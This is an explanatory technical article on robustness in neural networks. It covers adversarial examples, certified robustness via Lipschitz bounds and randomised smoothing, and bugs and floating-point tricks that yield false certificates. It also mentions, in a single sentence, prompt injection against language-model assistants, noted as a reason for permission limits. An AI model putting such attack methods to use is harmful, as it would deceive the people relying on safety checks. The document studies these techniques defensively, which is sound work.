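# Robust-by-design neural networks: how far training and architecture can replace system-level protection

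## What it means for a model to be robust and for a system to be resilient

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to examples. A very small change to its input can sometimes change its output completely. Robust-by-design training is any choice of architecture, loss function (the quantity that training minimises) or training data meant to make the network itself withstand such disturbances. Engineers who use a network in a car, a malware scanner or an office assistant also add system-level protection: monitors, filters, backup components, fallback modes and limits on what the software may do. This protection adds expense, slows the system or makes it less useful, so engineers have reason to hope that a more robust network would need less of it. Whether it does depends on how the network's errors lead to failures of the whole system, and automatic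 brakes are a good example.

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle. The braking system uses radar for the last 30 metres and, beyond that, a camera and an image classifier, a network that labels each picture as containing a car or not. The safety requirement is that the distance between the vehicles never falls to zero. They ran the simulation once with a perfect classifier and once with one that is always wrong, over starting speeds up to 40 mph and distances up to 60 metres. Where both runs ended the same way, the classifier made no difference to the outcome. For the remaining starting speeds and distances, they looked for pictures that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, gets wrong.

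Such a mistake ended in a collision when the car was travelling at 25 mph, 40 metres from the obstacle, but not at 28 mph and 50 metres. The car also crashed from 27 mph at 45 metres. When the researchers moved that obstacle sideways to a position where AlexNet recognised it, the car avoided it, so the misclassification had caused the crash. A second network, Inception-v3, missed a car at 4.88 metres, but this had no effect because the system does not use the classifier at that range. The simulated car crashed from any speed between 4 and 40 mph, whatever the classifier's output.

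A model-level error is a wrong output of the network, such as a missed car. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) defines a system-level failure as behaviour that violates the system's functional or safety requirements. For vehicles and robots, the requirement is often to stay out of a set of unsafe states, as in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026). A model is therefore robust if disturbances of its input rarely or never make it err, and a system is resilient if it still meets its requirements when one of its components errs.

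A system can also fail when its network makes no error. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, tested SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system, in a simulator. In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK detected the pedestrian in the first possible camera frame and braked, but two scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car moving at 16 metres per second, and no improvement to the network would have helped.

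*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports the same mismatch for disturbances of a vehicle's camera and its lidar, a laser range sensor. At its lowest intensity, one lidar disturbance with only a modest effect on the object detector ended the drive after 10% of the course. Other disturbances had comparatively strong effects on the detector, but the vehicle finished the course at every intensity. Strong degradation of the detector was "neither necessary nor sufficient for system-level failure".

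### Adversarial examples and random noise

Research on deliberate disturbances of this kind took off in 2013 with independent work by two groups. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013 and posted online four years later, attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Removing keywords tends to corrupt a PDF, but adding them is easy, so the attack only added keywords, up to a fixed number. It chose which ones to add by following the gradient of the detector's suspicion score in the direction that lowers the score fastest. A linear detector, whose score is a weighted sum of the counts, almost always missed the malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. Attackers without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a copy on 100 files that the original had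 labelled.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example" for an input with a small, deliberate change that makes the model err. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel brightness between 0 and 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise of about 1 per pixel made the digits hardly readable to a person, but accuracy was still 51%.

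Geometry explains most of the difference. If a flat boundary separates two classes and an input lies at distance r from it, an attacker who moves the input straight at the boundary needs a change of length r. Only about 1/√d of the length of a random change in d dimensions lies along that direction, so noise must be about √d times as long to cause an error. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves this for classifiers with flat boundaries. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the factor is around 28. The exact factor depends on how often the noise is allowed to cause an error. In an example with 2,500 dimensions, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) puts the tolerance for random noise at no less than 15 times the tolerance for adversarial noise.

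A network can thus pass any number of tests with random noise and still have an adversarial example very close to every input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that such inputs are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance unless the disturbance is large. How much they matter to a system depends partly on whether anyone is looking for them, as malware authors certainly are. Borg and colleagues, whose system brakes for pedestrians on country roads, left attacks out of their safety case.

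Adversarial examples built for one network can also fool another, which makes a second network less reliable as a backup. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training data. They built adversarial examples for one, enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, and fed them to the other, which misclassified 43% of them. Random noise of the same size produced an error rate of 2.7%.

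### Budgets, norms and three measures of accuracy

Any statement about robustness needs a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest input change considered, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all input values. It suits the PDF attack, where a budget of 10 means ten extra keywords. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value.

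The measured size of a change depends heavily on the norm. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Raising each value by one brightness step out of 255 produces a change of 0.004 in ℓ∞, 0.22 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. A small limit in any of these norms excludes the effects of fog or a tilted camera, which alter most of the values considerably but not what the picture shows.

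Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. True robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs for which the model gives the correct class at every point within distance ε of the input. Computing it exactly is intractable for neural networks of useful size, so researchers compute upper and lower bounds instead.

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks that the testers tried. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, because a better one might succeed. Empirical robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the share of test inputs where the model is truly robust.

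Certified robust accuracy starts from a certificate, a proved radius around an input within which the prediction cannot change. (For some networks the radius follows from the gap between the two highest scores and a known limit on the network's sensitivity.) The measure counts the inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certificate is at least ε. Every input in this count is truly robust, but a cautious proof will miss some that are, so the figure is a lower bound. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, put the two together:

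certified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

The chain holds only when the model, inputs, norm and budget are the same throughout. Chiron and colleagues report 63.06% certified and 53.04% empirical robust accuracy for one of their CIFAR-10 networks. The certified figure can be higher because it uses an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, about 0.14, while the empirical one uses a budget of 0.5.

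In the same experiments, a standard network reached 92.95% clean accuracy and 0.28% under AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to raise the model's loss as far as the budget allows, lowered clean accuracy to 86.99% and raised empirical robust accuracy to 61.88%.

The 2013 PDF study already showed how far the upper bound can mislead. The neural networks at first looked much harder to evade than the linear detectors because their scores were nearly flat over large regions, which left the attack no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the malicious file towards typical legitimate ones, the same networks missed many more files. According to Brau and colleagues, a defence usually holds against known attacks until stronger or merely better-tuned ones weaken it.

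Certificates avoid that cycle, but they only establish that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network that confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a road sign can be certified to make the same mistake on every nearby image.

### Protection around the model

In SMIRK, several layers work together. Radar first finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds. The network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, an anomaly detector compares the image with the training data, and a rule engine rejects physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The brake manager acts only if these checks pass. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes an earlier design in which the system asks the driver to take over if an image is highly anomalous.

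| Protection | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor, such as an anomaly detector | Inputs or behaviour unlike anything in the training data | Errors on inputs that look ordinary |
| Filter, such as a rule engine | Inputs or outputs that break a stated rule | Errors that obey the rules |
| Redundancy, such as radar beside a camera | Errors that only one component makes | A shared failure: one input that defeats both |
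| Fallback mode, such as a handover or a controlled stop | Errors that some other part has already detected | Undetected errors, and emergencies that leave no time |
| Permission limit | Harmful actions outside the allowed set, whatever caused them | Harm done through allowed actions |

Permission limits matter most where a system can do many different things. An assistant built on a language model may follow an instruction hidden in a document it processes (prompt injection). A rule that the assistant cannot send email without the user's approval works even when this happens.

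Safety engineers call the stacking of such layers defence in depth. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) illustrates this numerically. In its model, raising the failure rate of the driving policy after late detection of a hazard makes little difference, because an accident by that route also needs a simultaneous perception failure, and the modellers chose a low rate for those. But an attacker or heavy rain can cause several failures at once.

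### Two tests of whether protection can be reduced

One way to test whether a model's robustness benefits the whole system is to replace the ordinary network with a more robust one, keep the sensors, planner, brakes and all the protections the same, and count collisions under the same disturbances. The other way is to keep the model the same and switch protections off and on.

Borg and colleagues ran a small version of the off/on test on recorded images. Switching on the anomaly detector cut false positives from 0.21% to 0.015% of images within 80 metres, against a target of at most 0.1%. Missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still within the permitted 7%. The trade-off makes sense in this car because the driver can brake for a pedestrian the system misses but has almost no chance to counteract sudden braking for a traffic cone. The test also shows that protection introduces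 errors. If a better network had met the false-positive target by itself, the anomaly detector would have done mostly harm on these images.

Neither test is enough alone. Let F(model, protection) be the rate of system failures for a given model with protection on or off. Comparing F(ordinary, on) with F(robust, on) shows whether the robust model makes the system fail less often. Comparing F(robust, on) with F(robust, off) shows whether the protection still prevents failures. The robust model has replaced the protection only if F(robust, off) is no higher than F(ordinary, on) and is low enough for the people who bear the risk. Attackers must be free to adapt to each configuration, and the disturbances must include some that the training did not cover, or the comparison will make the robust model look better than it is.

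Few studies fill in all of these cells, so most of the evidence is partial. A proof covers every disturbance within its budget, including ones nobody has thought of, but nothing outside its assumptions. Benchmarks of a model in isolation are easy to run and repeat, and they compare training methods well, but they measure only model-level errors. According to *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), vehicle validation usually starts with components and then moves to the full system. For that later stage, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) calls for tests that include object tracking, planning and control in a closed loop, where the car's movements change what its camera records next, and that measure outcomes such as collision rates. Such tests can answer the question directly, but only for the scenarios tested.

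Field measurements are more realistic than any simulation, but they seldom include a comparison case. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, the perception system detected the pedestrian about six seconds before impact and then kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown". Uber had also disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking. Either a steadier classifier or the factory-installed braking might have prevented the death, but a single crash is not enough to tell how much each would have contributed.

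## How a limit on sensitivity becomes a guarantee

A classifier network turns an input into a list of scores, one for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Its Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change of its input. For any two inputs x and x′, the lists of scores F(x) and F(x′) satisfy

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where the bars stand for length, here in the Euclidean norm, and L is the smallest number that makes this true for every pair of inputs. If L is 1, the scores never move further than the input has moved.

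### From margin to radius

The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest, and a disturbance has to close it to change the prediction. Suppose an attacker adds a disturbance of length r. The list of scores then moves by at most L · r. The most damaging way to spend that movement is to lower the top score by L · r/√2 and raise a rival's score by the same amount. By Pythagoras' theorem, the two changes together have length L · r, and they narrow the gap by √2 · L · r. No other movement of that length narrows it more. The top class therefore stays on top as long as √2 · L · r is smaller than the margin, which gives

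certified radius = margin / (√2 · L)

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved this result and used it to certify image classifiers. For a 1-Lipschitz network with a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.354. A network with a margin of 10 can have a smaller certified radius. If it has four layers that each magnify changes by up to 3, the best available limit on L may be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, which gives a radius of only 0.087.

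A margin is a poor measure of robustness without the Lipschitz constant L. As Chiron and colleagues point out, dividing all the scores by the same number shrinks the margin and L by the same factor, so the radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 that fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

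Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a sharper version that uses the last layer's weights. That layer usually computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the same internal values, so if two classes have similar weights, a disturbance moves their scores together and barely affects the gap between them. The sharper version replaces √2 · L with the constant of the earlier layers times the length of the difference between the two classes' weights. This gives one radius for each rival class, and the smallest is the certificate.

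The factor √2 applies to the Euclidean norm. According to Brau and colleagues, the factor is 2 in ℓ∞, where both scores can change by the full L · r, and 1 in ℓ1, where the two changes together can total at most L · r. L and the size of a given change also depend on the norm. A change of 8/255 in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74, about five times the radius of 0.354 in the first example. A change of length 0.354, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by only 1.6 brightness steps out of 255.

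Once L is known, computing the certificate takes a single run of the network, so a system can do this during operation and use the certificate as a monitor. Suppose an attacker has already altered the input by at most ε. If the altered input has a certificate of at least ε, the original lies within that radius and must have the same prediction, so the attack has not changed it. The system still needs a fallback for inputs whose certificate is too small.

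### Why the known limit is usually too high

The figure of 81 came from multiplying the layers' constants, which is valid for any chain of functions. If one layer magnifies a change by at most 3 and the next does the same, together they magnify it by at most 9. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, never magnifies a change, so its constant is 1.

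The product of the layers' maximum stretches equals the network's maximum stretch only if some change of the input is stretched by the maximum in every layer. Suppose the first layer triples horizontal changes and leaves vertical ones alone, while the second triples vertical changes and leaves horizontal ones alone. The product is 9, but the two layers together stretch every change by a factor of only 3.

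Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, measured the difference on small networks with two inputs, where a grid search comes close to the true Lipschitz constant.

| Layers | Product of layer constants | Constant found by grid search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The true constant hardly grew with depth, but the bound, which is the product of the layers' constants, grew rapidly. For AlexNet, the bound was 36 million. A refined method that examines consecutive pairs of layers lowered it to 5.45 million, but a margin of 10 would still certify a radius of only about a millionth.

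The product bound is loose partly because of how it treats activation functions. It holds for any activation that doesn't magnify changes, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that it doesn't use the fact that ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. For a network trained without any limit on sensitivity, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the product bound made the certified radius about 40 times too small. Using one constant for all inputs, instead of a local one around each image, reduced the radius by a further factor of only 1.13. A better estimate of the global constant would therefore have recovered most of the lost radius for that network.

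Computing the constant exactly is impractical in general. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard even for two layers, so the computing time of every known method grows unmanageably in the worst case. With three or more layers, even approximating the constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (2020) presents a method that finds the exact value for a limited region of inputs, in ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but its worst-case computing time is also unmanageable.

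A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each, so the brute-force way to find its Lipschitz constant is to list the regions and take the steepest slope. With d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons in each hidden layer, there can be about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. Ten inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons (ℓ = 3) already give 10^40. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that brute force is essentially the best possible method, assuming a standard conjecture about computing time. These results concern arbitrary networks, but a designer who makes every layer 1-Lipschitz from the start knows that the product of the layers' constants is 1 and doesn't need to search for the network's constant.

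### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing obtains a Lipschitz limit without changing the network's layers. As Delattre and Cao (2025) explain in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, it makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, has the network classify them and outputs the class with the most votes. If an attacker shifts the input by much less than σ, the distribution of noisy copies barely changes, so the vote shares can barely change either, however erratic the network is on individual copies.

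To turn this into a radius, let p_A and p_B be the vote shares of the top two classes over infinitely many copies. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. For each class, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the network, as Brau and colleagues explain. The gap between two classes can therefore shrink by at most 2/σ per unit, and dividing the gap by this rate gives

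certified radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. As before, the radius is the margin divided by the fastest rate at which the margin can shrink.

Because the limit depends only on σ, smoothing works with networks that have no usable Lipschitz constant of their own. It can also combine existing models. A diffusion model removes the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it, and the certificate still holds because the two models together count as the network. Delattre and Cao put the largest radii from smoothing at about 3, compared with about 0.5 for networks with built-in Lipschitz limits. More noise gives larger radii but lowers clean accuracy.

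The extra computation happens at run time. Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so the system estimates them, typically using 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies of every input, and the certificate holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence. If a network needs 10 milliseconds per image, processing 10,000 copies in sequence takes 100 seconds. Parallel hardware shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. The delay may be acceptable for a medical scan, but not for a braking system.

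### What a certificate leaves unproved

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so some wrong predictions are also certified, sometimes many. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) certified 46.12% of CIFAR-10 test images at a Euclidean budget of 0.141 for one of their networks. Only 35.95% of the test images were both certified and classified correctly, so more than a fifth of the certified predictions were wrong.

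The guarantee also holds only within the stated radius, measured in the stated norm. A radius of 0.141, for example, is too small to cover brightening every value of the image by one step. A certificate covers a single prediction, so a system whose outputs affect its later inputs needs a further argument.

### Errors in the software that issues certificates

The proof assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers and a correctly computed L, but a deployed certifier may round its numbers and contain bugs. Tobler and colleagues found several ways to get false certificates from the published code of an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues.

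The most damaging bug was in the calculation of spectral norms. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added a tiny constant to the length of a vector. For layers with very small weights, this constant was larger than the true length, and the estimate of L was far too low. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer while doubling those in the last, which leaves the network's real sensitivity essentially unchanged. The code then reported 98.42% certified robust accuracy at a budget of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the code had certified.

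The code also certified, at any radius, any input for which the network scored all classes equally, although such an input lies exactly on the boundary between classes. This happened because the code ignored rivals that tied with the winning class. For networks with extremely small weights, rounding could turn the estimate of L into 0, which makes every radius infinite.

The method for estimating spectral norms was also unsafe, so fixing these bugs would not have been enough. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction of greatest stretch. Any vector's stretch is at most the maximum, so stopping early gives a value of L that is too low and a radius that is too large. Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its transpose, then takes the square root of the sum of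 the resulting matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than that matrix's spectral norm. It then takes further roots to undo the multiplications.

Tobler and colleagues built a new certifier that uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. They wrote it in Dafny, a language whose tools check a proof that the program meets its specification. On an MNIST network, the certifier certified 95.74% of test images at a budget of 0.3, nearly matching the unverified code's 95.76%. It only works on simple networks, and computing the constants for the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours. After that, each prediction took about 8 milliseconds to certify.

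The Dafny proof assumes that the network also calculates with exact numbers, but real networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already used such rounding to refute the results of other verification programs, and *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes similar attacks on certified radii. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that Lipschitz certificates are vulnerable too, even though they tend to underestimate robustness, by finding false certificates from the Dafny program on all three networks tested.

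The danger is slight for honestly trained networks. The false certificates had radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and a search at the usual budgets found none among the test images. The danger is greater when an attacker supplies the network. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. The two changes cancel almost perfectly in exact arithmetic, but leave large rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 test images at a budget of 0.3, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, at least 370 were false, or 7.9% of those issued. An organisation that downloads a network with impressive certificates therefore has to trust whoever produced the weights, or use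 a certifier that accounts for rounding.

Murray developed a certifier that requires a larger margin to allow for the worst rounding error at the input and anywhere within the radius. It rejected every certificate known to be false. On the honest MNIST network, the share of certified images fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, but rose to 32.95% when the certifier used measurements from a more precise run of the network before deployment. A machine-checked proof covers the certifier's mathematics but not the Python program that implements it.

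## How training and architecture impose the limit

A useful certificate needs a small, known Lipschitz constant and a large margin, and ordinary training provides neither. A designer can add a smoothness penalty to the training loss, which discourages sensitivity but doesn't guarantee a limit. A stricter option is to build every layer so that it cannot magnify a change in its input, whatever weights training produces. Networks built this way also need a special loss, because their margins otherwise stay small.

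### Penalising the slope of the loss

The oldest smoothness penalty dates from 1991, long before the discovery of adversarial examples. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun wanted networks to do better on new data, so they penalised the input gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each input value. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) writes the penalty for modern classifiers as

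training loss = H(x) + λ · ‖∇ₓH(x)‖²

Here H is the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class), ∇ₓH is the input gradient, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and LeCun called the method double backpropagation. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing slopes, works backwards through a network. Their method runs it once to find the input gradient and again to find how each weight affects that gradient. According to *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), Drucker and LeCun had to work out the derivatives by hand.

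A small disturbance to the input raises the loss by roughly the slope times the distance. The worst disturbance of ℓ2 length ε therefore adds about ε times the length of the input gradient, and the worst disturbance of ℓ∞ size ε adds about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Penalizing these quantities during training approximates adversarial training without a search for adversarial examples. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) cites a proof that double backpropagation is equivalent to adversarial training with ℓ2 disturbances. But the approximation assumes the loss is linear near each input, so it suits only small disturbances.

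A Jacobian penalty, λ · ‖J(x)‖², penalises the slopes of every class score with respect to the input. Calculating it exactly usually takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) found that penalising the Jacobian had some effect against attacks but was not enough without adversarial training.

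*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) describes a way to calculate the penalty on the loss with less computation. The method finds the direction of the input gradient, takes a small step in that direction and measures how much the loss changes. This needs only two ordinary backward passes, so it is considerably faster on large networks.

For years these penalties could not compete with adversarial training on large datasets. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) came much closer on ImageNet. It penalised the sum of the absolute slopes, to match an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and used AutoAttack to test a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier.

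| Training | Network passes per batch | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 84.19% | 0.00% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 5 | 77.78% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 8 | 77.20% | 56.12% |

How well the penalty worked depended on the activation function. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the penalty to ResNet-50, an older network that uses ReLU, clean accuracy fell sharply and robust accuracy barely rose. After they replaced ReLU with GELU, which has a similar shape but no kink, the penalty worked almost as well as adversarial training. This is probably because a ReLU network's slopes are constant within each region of the input space and jump at the borders, so the slope at a training image doesn't show whether a neighboring region is much steeper.

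Input-gradient penalties do not produce a certificate because they measure slopes only at the training images, and a network can be flat at an image and steep a short distance away.

### Penalising the weights

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, control the weight matrices instead. For each matrix W, the training loss gains the term

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The entries of WᵀW are the dot products of W's columns, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The norm here is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero only when all columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. A square matrix with such columns is orthogonal. It rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so its spectral norm is 1. Stretching one direction by a factor of 1.2 adds (β/2) × 0.19 to the penalty, and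 shrinking one to 0.8 of its length adds (β/2) × 0.13.

Brau and colleagues show that, with the right step size, gradient descent on this penalty alone is the same as a known algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. Each step replaces a stretch factor s with s(3 − s²)/2, so a factor of 0.8 becomes 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997. Running the algorithm to the end after every weight update would take too much computation, and the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality, so the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal. If each of 20 layers still stretches some direction by a factor of 1.05, the product of their Lipschitz constants is 2.65.

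A penalty on weights has an advantage over one on input gradients because the weights are the same for every input. A designer can therefore compute their spectral norms after training and obtain a valid Lipschitz limit, although the penalty doesn't set that limit in advance.

### Layers that cannot magnify a change

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, which makes the layer 1-Lipschitz if the norm is correct. The norm is usually estimated by power iteration, which approaches it from below. For a matrix that triples horizontal changes and leaves vertical ones unchanged, the true norm is 3, and power iteration from a diagonal vector gives successive estimates of 2.24, 2.98 and 2.9998. Dividing by the first estimate would leave a layer that still magnifies some changes by a factor of 1.34. Small errors also compound with depth. If the estimates are 1% too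 low in each of 32 layers, the network may magnify changes by a factor of up to 1.38, while its certificates are based on a limit of 1.

Even with an exact norm, the method still leaves a matrix stretching some directions less than others. The matrix in the example then has stretch factors of 1 and 1/3, so ten such layers could shrink a vertical change by a factor of 59,049. A network that shrinks most changes has small margins, and its training signal fades as it passes back through the layers. Most designs therefore aim for orthogonal matrices, which preserve every length.

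The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) of Prach and Lampert needs no iteration. It divides each column of an unconstrained matrix θ by the square root of a sum: the absolute values of that column's dot products with every column, itself included. If the columns are perpendicular, the sum is the column's squared length, and the result is orthogonal. Columns that aren't perpendicular can reinforce each other, and the larger divisor compensates for this. For the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the divisors are √2 and √3, and the layer's stretch factors are 1 and 0.41. The limit always holds, but the layer may shrink some directions. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) cites experiments in which such layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

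The Cayley map produces an exactly orthogonal matrix. It first forms A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric: swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. It then computes

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

The simplest example has two inputs and A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], written row by row. Then

I − A = [[1, −1], [1, 1]]

(I + A)⁻¹ = ½ · [[1, −1], [1, 1]]

W = [[0, −1], [1, 0]]

This W sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), so it is a rotation by 90 degrees. Replacing the entries 1 and −1 with a and −a gives a rotation by twice the angle whose tangent is a. Every value of a gives a rotation, so training can adjust a freely.

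The same thing happens in any number of dimensions because a skew-symmetric matrix A turns every vector y into a vector Ay perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, y + Ay and y − Ay then have the same length, and W maps the first to the second. The drawback is that every training step requires a matrix inversion for each layer.

The exponential map, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, also gives an orthogonal matrix when A is skew-symmetric. For the matrix above, it gives a rotation by one radian, about 57 degrees, in the opposite direction. A computer has to cut the series short, and stopping after A²/2 in this example would magnify every change by a factor of 1.12. Skew-orthogonal convolution (SOC) is a layer based on this map. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work showing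 that SOC's truncated series can break the 1-Lipschitz limit. They also found that LOT, a layer that approximates a matrix square root by iteration, was not orthogonal with a common random initialisation, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

Their own layer uses a block reflector, which needs no approximation:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The matrix V can be any tall matrix with independent columns. W reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by those columns and leaves the rest unchanged, as a mirror does. If V has the single column (1, 1), W sends (1, 0) to (0, −1). The matrix to invert is small when V has far fewer columns than W. But a single layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, because block reflectors are always symmetric. None equals the 90-degree rotation above, although two in succession can produce it.

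Image networks mostly use convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. Making the kernel orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. A Fourier transform can turn the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each spatial frequency, and the designer can then make each matrix orthogonal with the Cayley map or a block reflector. Every layer then needs Fourier transforms, both during training and when the finished network runs. The calculation also involves complex numbers, which Hu and colleagues say prevent it from making full use of fast low-precision hardware.

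Residual layers add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. An ordinary residual layer, x + g(x), can double a change even if g is 1-Lipschitz. The convex potential layer (CPL) subtracts a carefully scaled correction:

x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀ ReLU(θx + b)

Here ‖θ‖ is the spectral norm of θ, and b is a list of constants called biases. ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, so the correction subtracts between zero and two times the change's component along each of a set of perpendicular directions. This multiplies each component by a factor between −1 and 1, so the change cannot grow. The formula requires the spectral norm, with the usual risk of underestimating it. A related design, SLL, replaces that norm with divisors like those of the almost-orthogonal layer.

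### Keeping the weights orthogonal during training

LipNeXt, developed by Hu and colleagues, trains orthogonal weight matrices directly instead of computing them from free parameters. Each weight matrix X starts out orthogonal, and training only rotates it. An ordinary update adds a small matrix to X, which would destroy orthogonality. LipNeXt removes the part of the gradient that would do this, converts the remainder into a small skew-symmetric matrix A, and multiplies X by exp(A). Because exp(A) is orthogonal, its product with X is too, so the update preserves the 1-Lipschitz limit.

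Computing exp(A) exactly at every step would be slow, and the updates in large networks are small enough that a few terms of the series suffice. If the square root of the sum of A's squared entries is below 0.05, LipNeXt stops after A²/2, which causes a stretching error of less than two ten-millionths. It uses more terms for larger updates and the exact exponential for very large ones. The errors add up over thousands of steps, so after every pass through the training data LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

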